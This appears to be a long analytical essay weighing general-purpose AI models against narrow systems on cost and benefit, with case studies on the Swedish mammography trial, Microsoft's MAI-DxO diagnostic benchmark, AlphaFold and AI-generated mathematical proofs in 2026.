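People use chatbots for far more than 1,000 kinds of work, but most of these, such as writing a village council's minutes, would never justify a $20 million system. Once a general-purpose model exists, it can do such jobs for almost nothing, a benefit the table leaves out. But a few tasks may account for most of the value. If 50 narrow systems could provide 90% of it, they would cost $1 billion, and the remaining $4 billion would be a lot to pay for the last 10%.

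The table also doesn't account for differences in quality. A diagnostic system that catches more cancers than a general model could be worth its $20 million cost even if the general model would read the same scans for free.

A firm that already has a good general-purpose model has already spent the first $5 billion. Spending another $5 billion on its next model makes sense only if the tasks that model adds or does better are worth the cost. The case for building one general model instead of hundreds of narrow ones therefore does not establish that firms should pursue superintelligence. If later models cost more and add fewer valuable tasks, the next one could be a waste of money even for a firm that was right to build a general-purpose model.

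### Distillation and small models

A firm can pursue both superintelligence and narrower systems. In distillation, developers collect examples of a chosen task, have a large model (the "teacher") answer them, and train a small model (the "student") to produce the same answers. If developers also train the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible answer, it learns which wrong answers are nearly right and which are absurd. The student can be much cheaper to run because it doesn't need the rest of the teacher's abilities.

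The Chinese developer DeepSeek tested how much a teacher model helps a smaller one. In January 2025 it released six small models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with the help of its large reasoning model, R1. One of the six, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems on a difficult American mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained through large-scale trial and error, without a teacher, solved 47%. Small models have improved a lot since then, and the best open ones now trail the most capable models by a year or less.

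Small models suit agents because much of an agent's work is routine. An agent that handles insurance claims might call a model 100 times to read forms, fill in fields and check dates, and only occasionally need a difficult judgement. Researchers at Nvidia looked at three open-source agents in 2025 and estimated that small models could take over 40% to 70% of their calls. If a small model costs a tenth as much per call, this would cut the agent's total bill by 36% to 63%. The researchers made the estimate by judging which calls looked simple, and a real system would lose some of the savings whenever it mistakenly sent a hard case to the small model.

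Distillation lowers the cost of a narrow system by using a large model as its teacher. If a good teacher reduces that cost from $20 million to $2 million, the break-even point in the first row of the table rises from 250 tasks to 2,500, which makes narrow systems look much more attractive. But somebody has to pay for the teacher. As with Claude's two uses at Anthropic, the cost of the large model is a joint cost, so a critic can't count the savings from small models while treating the whole cost of their teachers as waste.

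The developer of the teacher model may not recover its costs either, if rivals can imitate the model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to build. Firms would then have a reason to spend less on frontier models than would be best for society, which is the opposite of the problem critics describe. This applies only to models good enough for others to want to copy.

### Drexler's services and the pull towards generality

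Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, imagined specialisation on a much larger scale. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, rejects the usual picture of superintelligence as a single mind with its own goals. He expects AI to develop as an expanding collection of services, each of which does certain tasks. Slides for a talk he gave that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, set out the reasoning in steps:

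1. AI systems come from research and development, and what they do is perform tasks.
2. Research and development is itself a set of tasks, so AI can automate it.
3. Automated research improves the technology, including the technology for doing research.
4. The process eventually provides a service for nearly any task, including the task of developing new services.

Together the services could do whatever a general intelligence could, although no single service would need to be general. Agents would be one more product, not "a natural or necessary engine of progress" (Drexler, quoted in *Comprehensive AI services*).

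Drexler's proposal differs from the usual case for narrow AI because it leads to superhuman ability in all areas, through a version of recursive self-improvement. He prefers services more for safety than for cost. If he is right, specialising wouldn't stop AI as a whole from becoming superintelligent, and it wouldn't necessarily be cheap, since somebody would have to develop all those services.

Drexler seems to have been right about the second and third steps in automating research, but so far a single general-purpose model at Anthropic does much of the work he expected to be divided among services.

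Competition may explain why. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, argues that companies using AI that only gives advice will fall behind rivals whose AI can act. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person to carry out its suggestions. It can also become more intelligent by acting, for instance by deciding which data to collect or when to consult outside software. The research institute RAND has modelled the size of the incentive. In its "Agent World" scenario, where AI acts autonomously, economies are nearly four times larger by 2045 than in a scenario with less autonomous AI. If the gap began to open in 2025, that would mean growing about 7% a year faster. The scenario assumes that developers find a way to keep the agents safe, so it is a better measure of the incentive than of the likely result.

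Agency and breadth are different. A trading program can act on its own using only share prices, while a chatbot can discuss any subject without being able to act. But agents that work in the open world tend to need breadth. An agent that organises business trips has to read emails, compare fares, interpret visa rules and dispute refunds with hotels. If a separate service handles each step, somebody has to define what each service passes to the next and what happens when a case fits none of them.

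El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite economic research showing the same thing in ordinary companies, where a firm has a strong reason to take over its supplier when the two can't easily write down everything their contract should cover. The harder a job is to specify, the stronger the case for one system that can do all of it. The argument for specification is therefore strongest for tasks such as computing a file's fingerprint, and weakest for the varied office work that AI firms most want to sell.

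The forum post *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* predicts that 1,000 narrow networks would outperform one general system with the same data and computing, and that people will never bother with AGI once someone has shown it to be possible. Businesses have instead bought general-purpose models in enormous quantities, as Anthropic's 13-fold growth in revenue shows. They may be overpaying for some routine work, and many will probably move it to small models as their bills grow. They have less reason to do so for work that changes from week to week, because the task may change before a narrow system that takes six months to build is finished.

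## Medicine: a narrow screening tool and Microsoft's "medical superintelligence"

Some medical work hardly changes from year to year, which gives a narrow system time to repay its cost. Radiologists, for example, look for much the same signs of cancer in every mammogram, and researchers in Sweden have tested a program that helps them do this in a study of more than 50,000 women. Microsoft has a broader aim it calls "medical superintelligence". The company presents this as safer than a superintelligence that can do everything, but the system it has built so far runs on general-purpose models.

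### The Swedish mammography trial

In Sweden's screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women either to that routine or to screening with AI support, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The trial, known as MASAI, used Transpara, a program from the company ScreenPoint Medical. Transpara is a convolutional neural network, a type of network suited to finding patterns in images. Screening with it worked like this:

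1. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. Transpara also marked suspicious areas in the images for the radiologists to check.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the full results. It focuses mainly on interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. The table also includes detection rates from an earlier analysis cited in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

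| Result | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity: share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity: share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the 12% difference in interval cancers was not. The rates in HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) work out to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other, a gap that chance could easily produce. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates this result by reporting that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. The researchers set out to show that AI support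 was no worse than two radiologists, and they succeeded.

Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. Some cancers would never have caused harm, and finding more of those raises sensitivity without helping anyone. However, most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the expert panel behind the European paper takes as a sign of real benefit. A clear drop in interval cancers would be better evidence, because these cancers tend to be more aggressive and more often fatal. The trial measured detection, so it can't show whether AI support saves lives.

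The saving in labour is clearer. In the interim analysis, AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, from 200,000 readings per 100,000 women to roughly 112,000. Breast radiologists are in short supply, so a screening programme could use the time saved even if detection had not improved.

This is the best evidence for a narrow system of the cases so far. Transpara does one job, needs no language model and has been tested in a large randomised trial. The Swedish Cancer Society, the regional cancer centres and the Swedish government funded the trial, so it didn't depend on investors hoping for superintelligence.

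But the researchers compared AI support with a second radiologist, not with a general-purpose model, so the trial doesn't show which kind of AI reads mammograms better. There may not be much room for improvement. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of the program used in the Swedish trial (1.7) with a newer one on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers.

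Other companies' programs performed about as well overall, and the researchers suggest that AI may be close to the limit of what it can do with these images alone. If a tumour doesn't yet show in the image, a more intelligent system won't find it there. A broader system might do better by combining the image with the woman's medical history, but that would be a different task.

### Suleyman's case for superintelligence with limits

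Microsoft's plan starts from a worry about controlling advanced AI. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a new superintelligence team that he will lead. The team aims to build "humanist superintelligence", by which he means very advanced AI that stays under human control and works on particular problems. He contrasts it with "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy".

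Suleyman expects an unlimited superintelligence to keep improving itself. Every laboratory, start-up and government would therefore have to keep it under control forever, and he writes that nobody he has met can explain how to guarantee this. He thinks a series of superintelligences for separate fields, each with limited autonomy, should be easier to control and still provide almost all the benefits. He admits that developers who take less care may move faster.

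Suleyman's argument is about safety, and he doesn't claim that specialised systems would cost less. He also uses "specialised" loosely. His three examples are medicine, clean energy and an AI companion for everyone. The companion is supposed to teach, organise, offer emotional support and help with creative work, which makes it about as general as a chatbot. It also sounds a lot like Meta's "personal superintelligence".

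Medicine is a better example of a single field, though a very wide one. Suleyman predicted that medical superintelligence would arrive within a few years and perform at expert level across the full range of diagnosis. He cited his company's work on difficult cases as evidence.

### A benchmark made from 304 difficult cases

Medical AI usually receives a patient's symptoms, test results and scans all at once and then names a disease, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains. A real doctor begins with much less and has to decide what to find out. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, built a benchmark to test this skill. They took 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published between 2017 and 2025 as challenges for its readers. Each test goes as follows:

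1. The doctor or AI receives a summary of two or three sentences, such as the patient's age and main complaint.
2. The doctor or AI asks questions or orders tests. A language model called the gatekeeper has the whole case file and reveals only what the request would uncover. If the published case doesn't include a test, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, so that a blank can't serve as a clue.
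3. Each visit adds $300 to the bill, and each test adds its price at a large American health system.
4. The doctor or AI commits to one diagnosis. Another model compares it with the published answer on a five-point scale, and a score of four or five counts as correct.

Microsoft's own system is the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO. An orchestrator is software that organises how a model works through a problem. This one makes a single language model play five members of a medical panel:

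- **Dr. Hypothesis** keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- **Dr. Test-Chooser** picks up to three tests that best distinguish between those diseases.
- **Dr. Challenger** looks for evidence against the favourite and suggests tests that could rule it out.
- **Dr. Stewardship** proposes cheaper ways to get the same information and rejects expensive tests that would reveal little.
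- **Dr. Checklist** makes sure that the tests exist and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a debate, the panel asks another question, orders tests or gives its diagnosis. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had secretly drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, working alone, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. With the orchestrator, o3 from the start considered exposure to poisons in the hospital, and it asked about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis. The total cost was $795.

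### Accuracy and cost

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 doctors to work through some of the same cases. They also tested several models, some alone and some with the orchestrator.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with the orchestrator and a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
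| o3 with the orchestrator, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several o3 panels, with another to choose the final answer | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The orchestrator improved o3's accuracy only slightly but cut costs substantially. Without a budget, it raised accuracy by about three percentage points and cut costs by 40%. With a budget, it cut costs by 69% and was still slightly more accurate than o3 alone.

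These savings are in medical tests, not computing. Running o3 cost about 15 cents a case, so replacing it with a small model that cost nothing to run would have saved 15 cents, compared with thousands of dollars for the tests. Low running costs are one of the main attractions of narrow systems, but they hardly matter for a difficult diagnosis.

Suleyman's essay makes the results sound better than they were. He wrote that the system reached 85%, that human doctors "max out at about 20%", and that doctors order many more expensive tests. But 20% was the doctors' average, and the best doctor scored 41%. The version that reached 85% also spent more than twice as much per case as the doctors. Another version spent less than the doctors but scored about 80%.

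### Who the doctors were

The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. All 21 were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, who in practice would have sent many of these patients to specialists. They spent an average of 12 minutes on each case and could not use search engines or other online sources, because they might have found the published answer. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that these conditions denied the doctors the textbooks, colleagues and other resources that doctors rely on, and that 21 people were too few for broad conclusions.

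Microsoft answered part of this criticism in October 2026 with a newer version of the study, published in *Science* and announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Doctors with textbooks and online references got 36% of the cases right, and those without got 22%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). MAI-DxO got 83%, so access to references helped the doctors a good deal but left most of the gap. The researchers also added more typical cases from an emergency department, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

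The new study still didn't include specialists or teams, a serious omission given how Microsoft defines medical superintelligence. According to *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), the company uses the term for AI that surpasses the best health systems now run by people, both in medical reasoning and in coordinating care at every stage. Outscoring a family doctor who is working alone is a much lower standard than surpassing a good hospital, which has cardiologists, pathologists and people who follow up on lost test results.

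Nori and colleagues also acknowledge that none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so they couldn't measure how often the system would find a disease that wasn't there. A tendency to suspect rare illnesses is useful in these cases, but it could be expensive and frightening in a clinic where most patients with a cough just have a cold.

### Trials with real patients

Only studies of patients can settle such doubts. Microsoft plans one with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will receive their normal care, and those who agree will also talk to MAI-DxO, so researchers can compare its assessments with the doctors'. This is a sensible next step, but because the AI won't direct treatment, the study can't show whether patients do better with it. As of late October, Microsoft had not given a start date.

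Google is further ahead. In October 2026 it published a *Lancet* study with the same hospital, in which its diagnostic chatbot, AMIE, talked to patients during real visits while doctors supervised live. A comment in *Nature Medicine* discusses how to test medical superintelligence. Its supplement, *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), finds that leading language models now match or beat clinicians on some reasoning tasks, but that most of the studies use simulated cases and don't establish safety or effectiveness in real care.

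The mammography program is therefore much better tested than Microsoft's system, partly because its trial began earlier, in 2021. Its narrowness also helped. Researchers could count the cancers it found and missed, and the version they tested was still a reasonable product when they finished. Microsoft's system can use a new model every few months, so a five-year trial would evaluate a version that was long obsolete by the end. Broad systems may need faster kinds of trial, or regulators may have to decide how far a result for one model applies to the next.

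### What the orchestrator runs on

One general-purpose model plays all five doctors by following instructions. Nori and colleagues wrote the prompts and the software that connects them, with advice from physicians, but didn't train any model on medical data or otherwise change its weights. They developed the system mainly on one OpenAI model and then ran it on others from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. The system raised the models' accuracy by 11 percentage points on average.

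Сизов gives later results for the difficult cases.

| Model | Alone | With the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and cheap model, did worse with Microsoft's orchestrator than GPT-5 did with a short, simple prompt, so the specialised software didn't make up for a weaker general-purpose model. On the emergency cases, which involve more ordinary medicine, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without the orchestrator.

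How much of the gain comes from the orchestrator depends on which change is made first. Switching from Gemini 2.5 Flash alone to GPT-5 raises accuracy by about 32 points, and the orchestrator then adds four. If the orchestrator comes first, it adds about 22 points, and switching to GPT-5 adds 14. A better model doesn't always make the orchestrator less useful. GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5 on its own but gained about 15 points from the orchestrator. In one case from the *Science* study, which 凤凰网 describes, GPT-5 alone investigated a patient's falls and weak legs as a nerve problem. With the orchestrator, it connected them to bleeding gums, stomach surgery and a diet with little fruit, and diagnosed scurvy.

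Nori and colleagues attribute the high scores to the models' breadth. They argue that medicine is too large for one person to master, so doctors become either generalists or specialists, while a leading language model combines a generalist's range with a specialist's depth. Yet Suleyman, one of the paper's authors, uses the same system in his essay to argue for specialisation. The two positions are compatible if specialisation means limiting what the system is allowed to do rather than what the underlying model knows, but such limits don't reduce the resources needed for training.

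Decades before language models, researchers built narrow diagnostic systems, some of which reached expert level in fields such as kidney disease, pathology and trauma care. These systems never spread widely, partly because experts had to supply detailed data for every new field on how likely each finding was with each disease. General-purpose models learned much of this from text. Diagnosis across all of medicine took more resources with narrow systems than with general-purpose models.

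### Whether specialising saved Microsoft money

MAI-DxO was probably cheap to develop compared with a frontier model, because Microsoft didn't train a new model for it. It relies on o3 and GPT-5, which OpenAI had already paid to develop. That spending is a joint cost, like the cost of teacher models in distillation, so MAI-DxO isn't evidence that firms could cheaply build medical systems *instead of* general-purpose models.

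Microsoft is also still building general-purpose models. A week before the *Science* paper appeared, it announced MAI-Base-2, a base model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active at a time. Suleyman told staff that it outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with a quarter of the training compute, according to 凤凰网科技's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类* (2026). That comparison covers only the first stage of training. Kantrowitz's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman* (2025) reports his 2025 prediction that models would become commodities and that most of the value would be in orchestration. A company that fully believed this could buy its models from the cheapest seller. Wanting to depend less on OpenAI is an understandable reason for Microsoft to build its own, but it means paying for both kinds of system.

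Another project, by Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, could be a fairer test of specialisation. They are building a model specifically for health care, which the clinic contrasts with general-purpose models, and Microsoft plans to release it in 2027. The case for separate medical models will be much stronger if this one outperforms the best general-purpose models on patients' records, and if Microsoft didn't build it from a general-purpose model.

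None of this implies that better medicine requires superintelligence. With the orchestrator and no budget limit, o3 solved about 82% of the difficult cases in 2025, and GPT-5.5 solved almost 87% in 2026. The two studies may not be fully comparable, but five points is a modest gain from a year of very expensive progress, and this benchmark leaves little room for further improvement. Hospitals might now learn more from a large trial of an existing model than from waiting for a stronger one. A trial would also cost far less than training the next frontier model, and a government or charity could pay for it, as in Sweden.

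## Protein structures and mathematics: specialised against general systems

Neither medical example compared a narrow system with a general one on the same task. Structural biology and mathematics allow a closer comparison, with opposite results. Biologists still predict protein shapes with specialised programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, the critics' favourite example of useful AI. In mathematics, specialised systems led in 2024, but general-purpose models overtook them and have since settled several of the subject's most famous problems.

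### How AlphaFold works

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does, and finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*:

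1. The program searches databases for similar chains in other species and lines them up. If two positions far apart on the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein.
2. A neural network uses these patterns to estimate the relative position of every pair of amino acids.
3. Another part of the network turns the estimates into coordinates for the atoms. The program feeds the result back through the network several times to refine it.
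4. AlphaFold gives each part of the structure a confidence score, so that biologists know which parts to trust.

Predicting protein structures suited a narrow system unusually well. The input is always a sequence and the output a set of coordinates. The Protein Data Bank, a free public archive, provided about 170,000 structures to learn from, which laboratories had worked out over several decades. Predictions were also easy to score, by measuring how far each predicted atom was from the real one. Since 1994 a competition called CASP has tested programs on structures that laboratories have found but not yet published. AlphaFold's median score in 2020 was 92.4 out of 100, and biologists informally treat about 90 as comparable to a laboratory result.

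### A cheap program and an expensive archive

Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold for about 11 days on 64 of Google's own AI chips. If the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed, the training used about 3 × 10²¹ operations. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, is about 33,000 times as large. On Nvidia's H100 chips, at the speed and price assumed earlier for 16-bit arithmetic, AlphaFold's final training run would take about 2,100 chip-hours and cost roughly $4,000.

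The $4,000 leaves out salaries, failed designs and, above all, the data. The Protein Data Bank's American operators have put the average cost of determining a structure at about $100,000. At that price, 170,000 structures cost $17 billion. Most of this was public money, which laboratories spent on their own research long before anyone could have built AlphaFold. Comparing the $4,000 with the price of a frontier model is therefore misleading, because AlphaFold's developer got its most expensive ingredient for free, while the frontier model's developer had to pay for most of what it needed. Few other archives like this one remain to train a model on.

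The benefits have been large, though. Google DeepMind has published more than 200 million predicted structures for free, and by its own count over three million researchers have used AlphaFold. It helped a team at Oxford see the shape of a malaria protein that they hoped to use in a vaccine. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

### Chatbots that call AlphaFold

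AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs. But it still can't choose a disease to work on or read a paper about it.

General-purpose models can do those things, and published work mostly shows them using structure predictors, not replacing them. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (2025), Swanson, Wu and colleagues had a team of agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, design nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that might bind to recent coronavirus variants. The agents chose three specialised programs, including a version of AlphaFold, and wrote the code to connect them. They produced 92 designs, two of which bound to recent variants particularly well in laboratory tests.

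This division of labour still makes sense, even though the agents of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4o. A protein with 400 amino acids has around 3,000 atoms, not counting hydrogen, and each needs three coordinates. Even if a language model could work out all 9,000 numbers, writing them down one token at a time would be a slow and expensive way to get what AlphaFold provides in minutes. The leading entries in CASP's 2024 round were specialised too, and many used AlphaFold as a component. A firm with an excellent general-purpose model has little reason to compete with a free program that the model can run.

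### From silver to gold at the Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives secondary-school students six hard problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on the problems. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It had learned by attempting millions of problems and reinforcing the approaches that led to proofs Lean accepted, much as earlier DeepMind programs learned chess by playing against themselves. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a program that deduces facts about diagrams from fixed rules.

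Together, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

Lean gave AlphaProof a clear score, but people had written few problems in Lean, so mathematics had no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank. DeepMind used Gemini, its general-purpose model, to translate about a million problems in ordinary language into many millions of formal ones. The best specialised system of 2024 therefore already depended on a general one for its training data.

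A year later, a version of Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the questions and wrote their proofs in English, within the contest's time limit. Google had given its model extra help, including a collection of good solutions and general hints on Olympiad problems, so the result wasn't a pure test of generality.

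Specialised systems had improved as well. Aristotle, from the start-up Harmonic, also solved five of the 2025 problems and proved its answers in Lean. Harmonic says its aim is "mathematical superintelligence", and it is one of the few firms openly pursuing superintelligence in a single domain. In 2025 specialised systems no longer led the general models but still matched them. They have been much less prominent in the results since then.

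### The problems that AI settled in 2026

The autumn's results concern very different parts of mathematics and computer science.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The question was whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof on September 8 that it can.

**The Unique Games Conjecture** concerns networks in which every point needs a colour, and every link has a rule that fixes the colour at one end once you know the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, it is easy to find, because you can try each colour at one point and follow the links. According to the conjecture, if the best colouring obeys, say, 99% of the rules, then with enough colours even finding one that obeys 1% is NP-hard. This means that a fast method would also solve a huge class of other problems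 that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, if the conjecture is true, many optimisation problems have no fast approximation even slightly better than a standard one, unless that whole class turns out to be easy.

**The Exponential Time Hypothesis.** 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. The new algorithms need only 2^o(*n*) steps, where o(*n*) falls below any fixed fraction of *n* once *n* is large enough, so the hypothesis is false.

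**The Riemann hypothesis.** Bernhard Riemann's conjecture of 1859 limits how far the number of primes below *x* can differ from a simple estimate. OpenAI's model had proved a weaker version in October, with an error of at most roughly *x*^(7/8), as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) explain in *On mass-produced math*. The full hypothesis lowers this limit to about *x*^(1/2). For *x* = 10²⁴, the limit drops from about 10²¹ to about 10¹².

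### Who proved them, and for how much

The table's main sources are OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). For Navier–Stokes, the main source is Willison (2026), a programmer who quotes OpenAI's figures in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The costs for Navier–Stokes and 3-SAT assume $50 per million output tokens, the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The firms' own costs may be quite different.

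| Result | System | Human input | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | Many agents running an unreleased OpenAI model | OpenAI chose the problems and launched the agents | 130 billion output tokens, or $6.5 million |
| Unique Games | An unreleased OpenAI model | No separate account; most results in the same release took one prompt | No separate figure; the release averaged about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |
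| Exponential Time Hypothesis (Anthropic's refutation) | An unreleased Claude research model | None for the core algorithm; staff helped to present it | 14 million output tokens, or $700 |
| Riemann hypothesis | Claude, working with the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge | Alpöge guided the search | Undisclosed |

None of these systems was a specialised theorem prover like AlphaProof. OpenAI says the model behind the Unique Games proof is an internal frontier model that it is working to release.

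The human contribution varied widely. In the October release, which covered 372 problems, most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Alpöge did much more for the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Steven Strogatz called Alpöge and Claude "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse", according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Alpöge steered the work from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

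The costs vary even more. By these figures, Navier–Stokes took over 9,000 times as many tokens as the core algorithm for 3-SAT. OpenAI was also running its agents on other open problems, and the whole effort used 300 billion tokens, worth $15 million at the same price.

Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the average October result cost $100 to $1,000. The price per success may be higher, because OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems to get results on 372. If each failure cost as much as a success, the price per success would be nearly 11 times higher (4,000 / 372), or about $1,100 to $11,000. The upper figure is around a month's pay for a university mathematician. The average is also a poor guide to the cost of the most famous results. For example, OpenAI's proof of the weaker Riemann result didn't come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues suspect it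 took far more than three hours.

Some of the 372 are more secure than others. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. By October 10 it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, though repairs are normal in research mathematics. The Unique Games proof has a Lean certificate. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians have verified it with several checkers, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

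### What the proofs are good for

Few people will find an immediate use for any of this. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so the main direct effect of proving it is that many theorems no longer have to assume it. Computer scientists will mostly use the Unique Games proof to identify which better approximations they can stop looking for.

The new algorithm for 3-SAT sounds more practical, but Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it just tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Szeider confirms that the Lean statement expresses the intended result, for a slightly weaker bound. The result matters because many other theorems relied on the hypothesis and have now lost that support.

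The ability to prove these theorems may be worth much more than the theorems themselves, which arguably have little economic value. Proving them also cost little compared with training the models. A customer with a difficult scheduling problem has no use for the Riemann hypothesis, but could find a model that reasons coherently for as long as these proofs required very useful.

The rush wasted some effort. OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes effort on September 1, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million reward each. One of the rumours concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the problem for almost a year. OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and announced it within a day of each other. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof*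 (2026) describes how three computer scientists hurried out a result of their own when they heard that an AI proof of Unique Games was coming. The second team to reach a theorem may find a better proof, but much of its effort only affects who gets the credit. Competition for prestige would cause this duplication even if neither firm wanted superintelligence.

### Failures and borrowed methods

OpenAI's model still failed on most of the problems it tried. Leech and colleagues point out that the 372 results in the October release are about 9% of the roughly 4,000 attempts, well below the 45% success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement.

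Some of the successes also rely heavily on older ideas. The proof of the weaker Riemann result includes a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes, but its main contribution is making two existing methods work together.

This is evidence against the view that AI now produces a new idea for every hard problem it works on. But combining known methods can still produce strong results. The mathematician Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a strong result without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis.

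### Proofs that nobody understands

Some mathematicians object to proofs that nobody can follow. Romero reports that Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said mathematics is about why something is true, and that the Riemann proof doesn't explain why. A person who proves a famous conjecture normally has to understand something new and can then teach it to others, but an AI system can produce the proof without giving anyone that understanding.

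Alpöge tried to write a readable version of the Riemann proof but gave up after more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Brian Conrad of Stanford University thought it outrageous that Alpöge had released a proof he didn't fully understand. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, wrote that the AI proof felt like the work of someone on psychedelics. Her husband, Aaronson, thought almost no human had yet understood any of the 372 October results.

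This is an external cost, which a firm's accounts leave out. OpenAI and Anthropic get publicity from a proof, while mathematicians have to do the slow work of finding out what it means. OpenAI has accepted part of the criticism. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it describes its later manuscripts as "raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise the study of them. It has also promised to pay for workshops and conferences.

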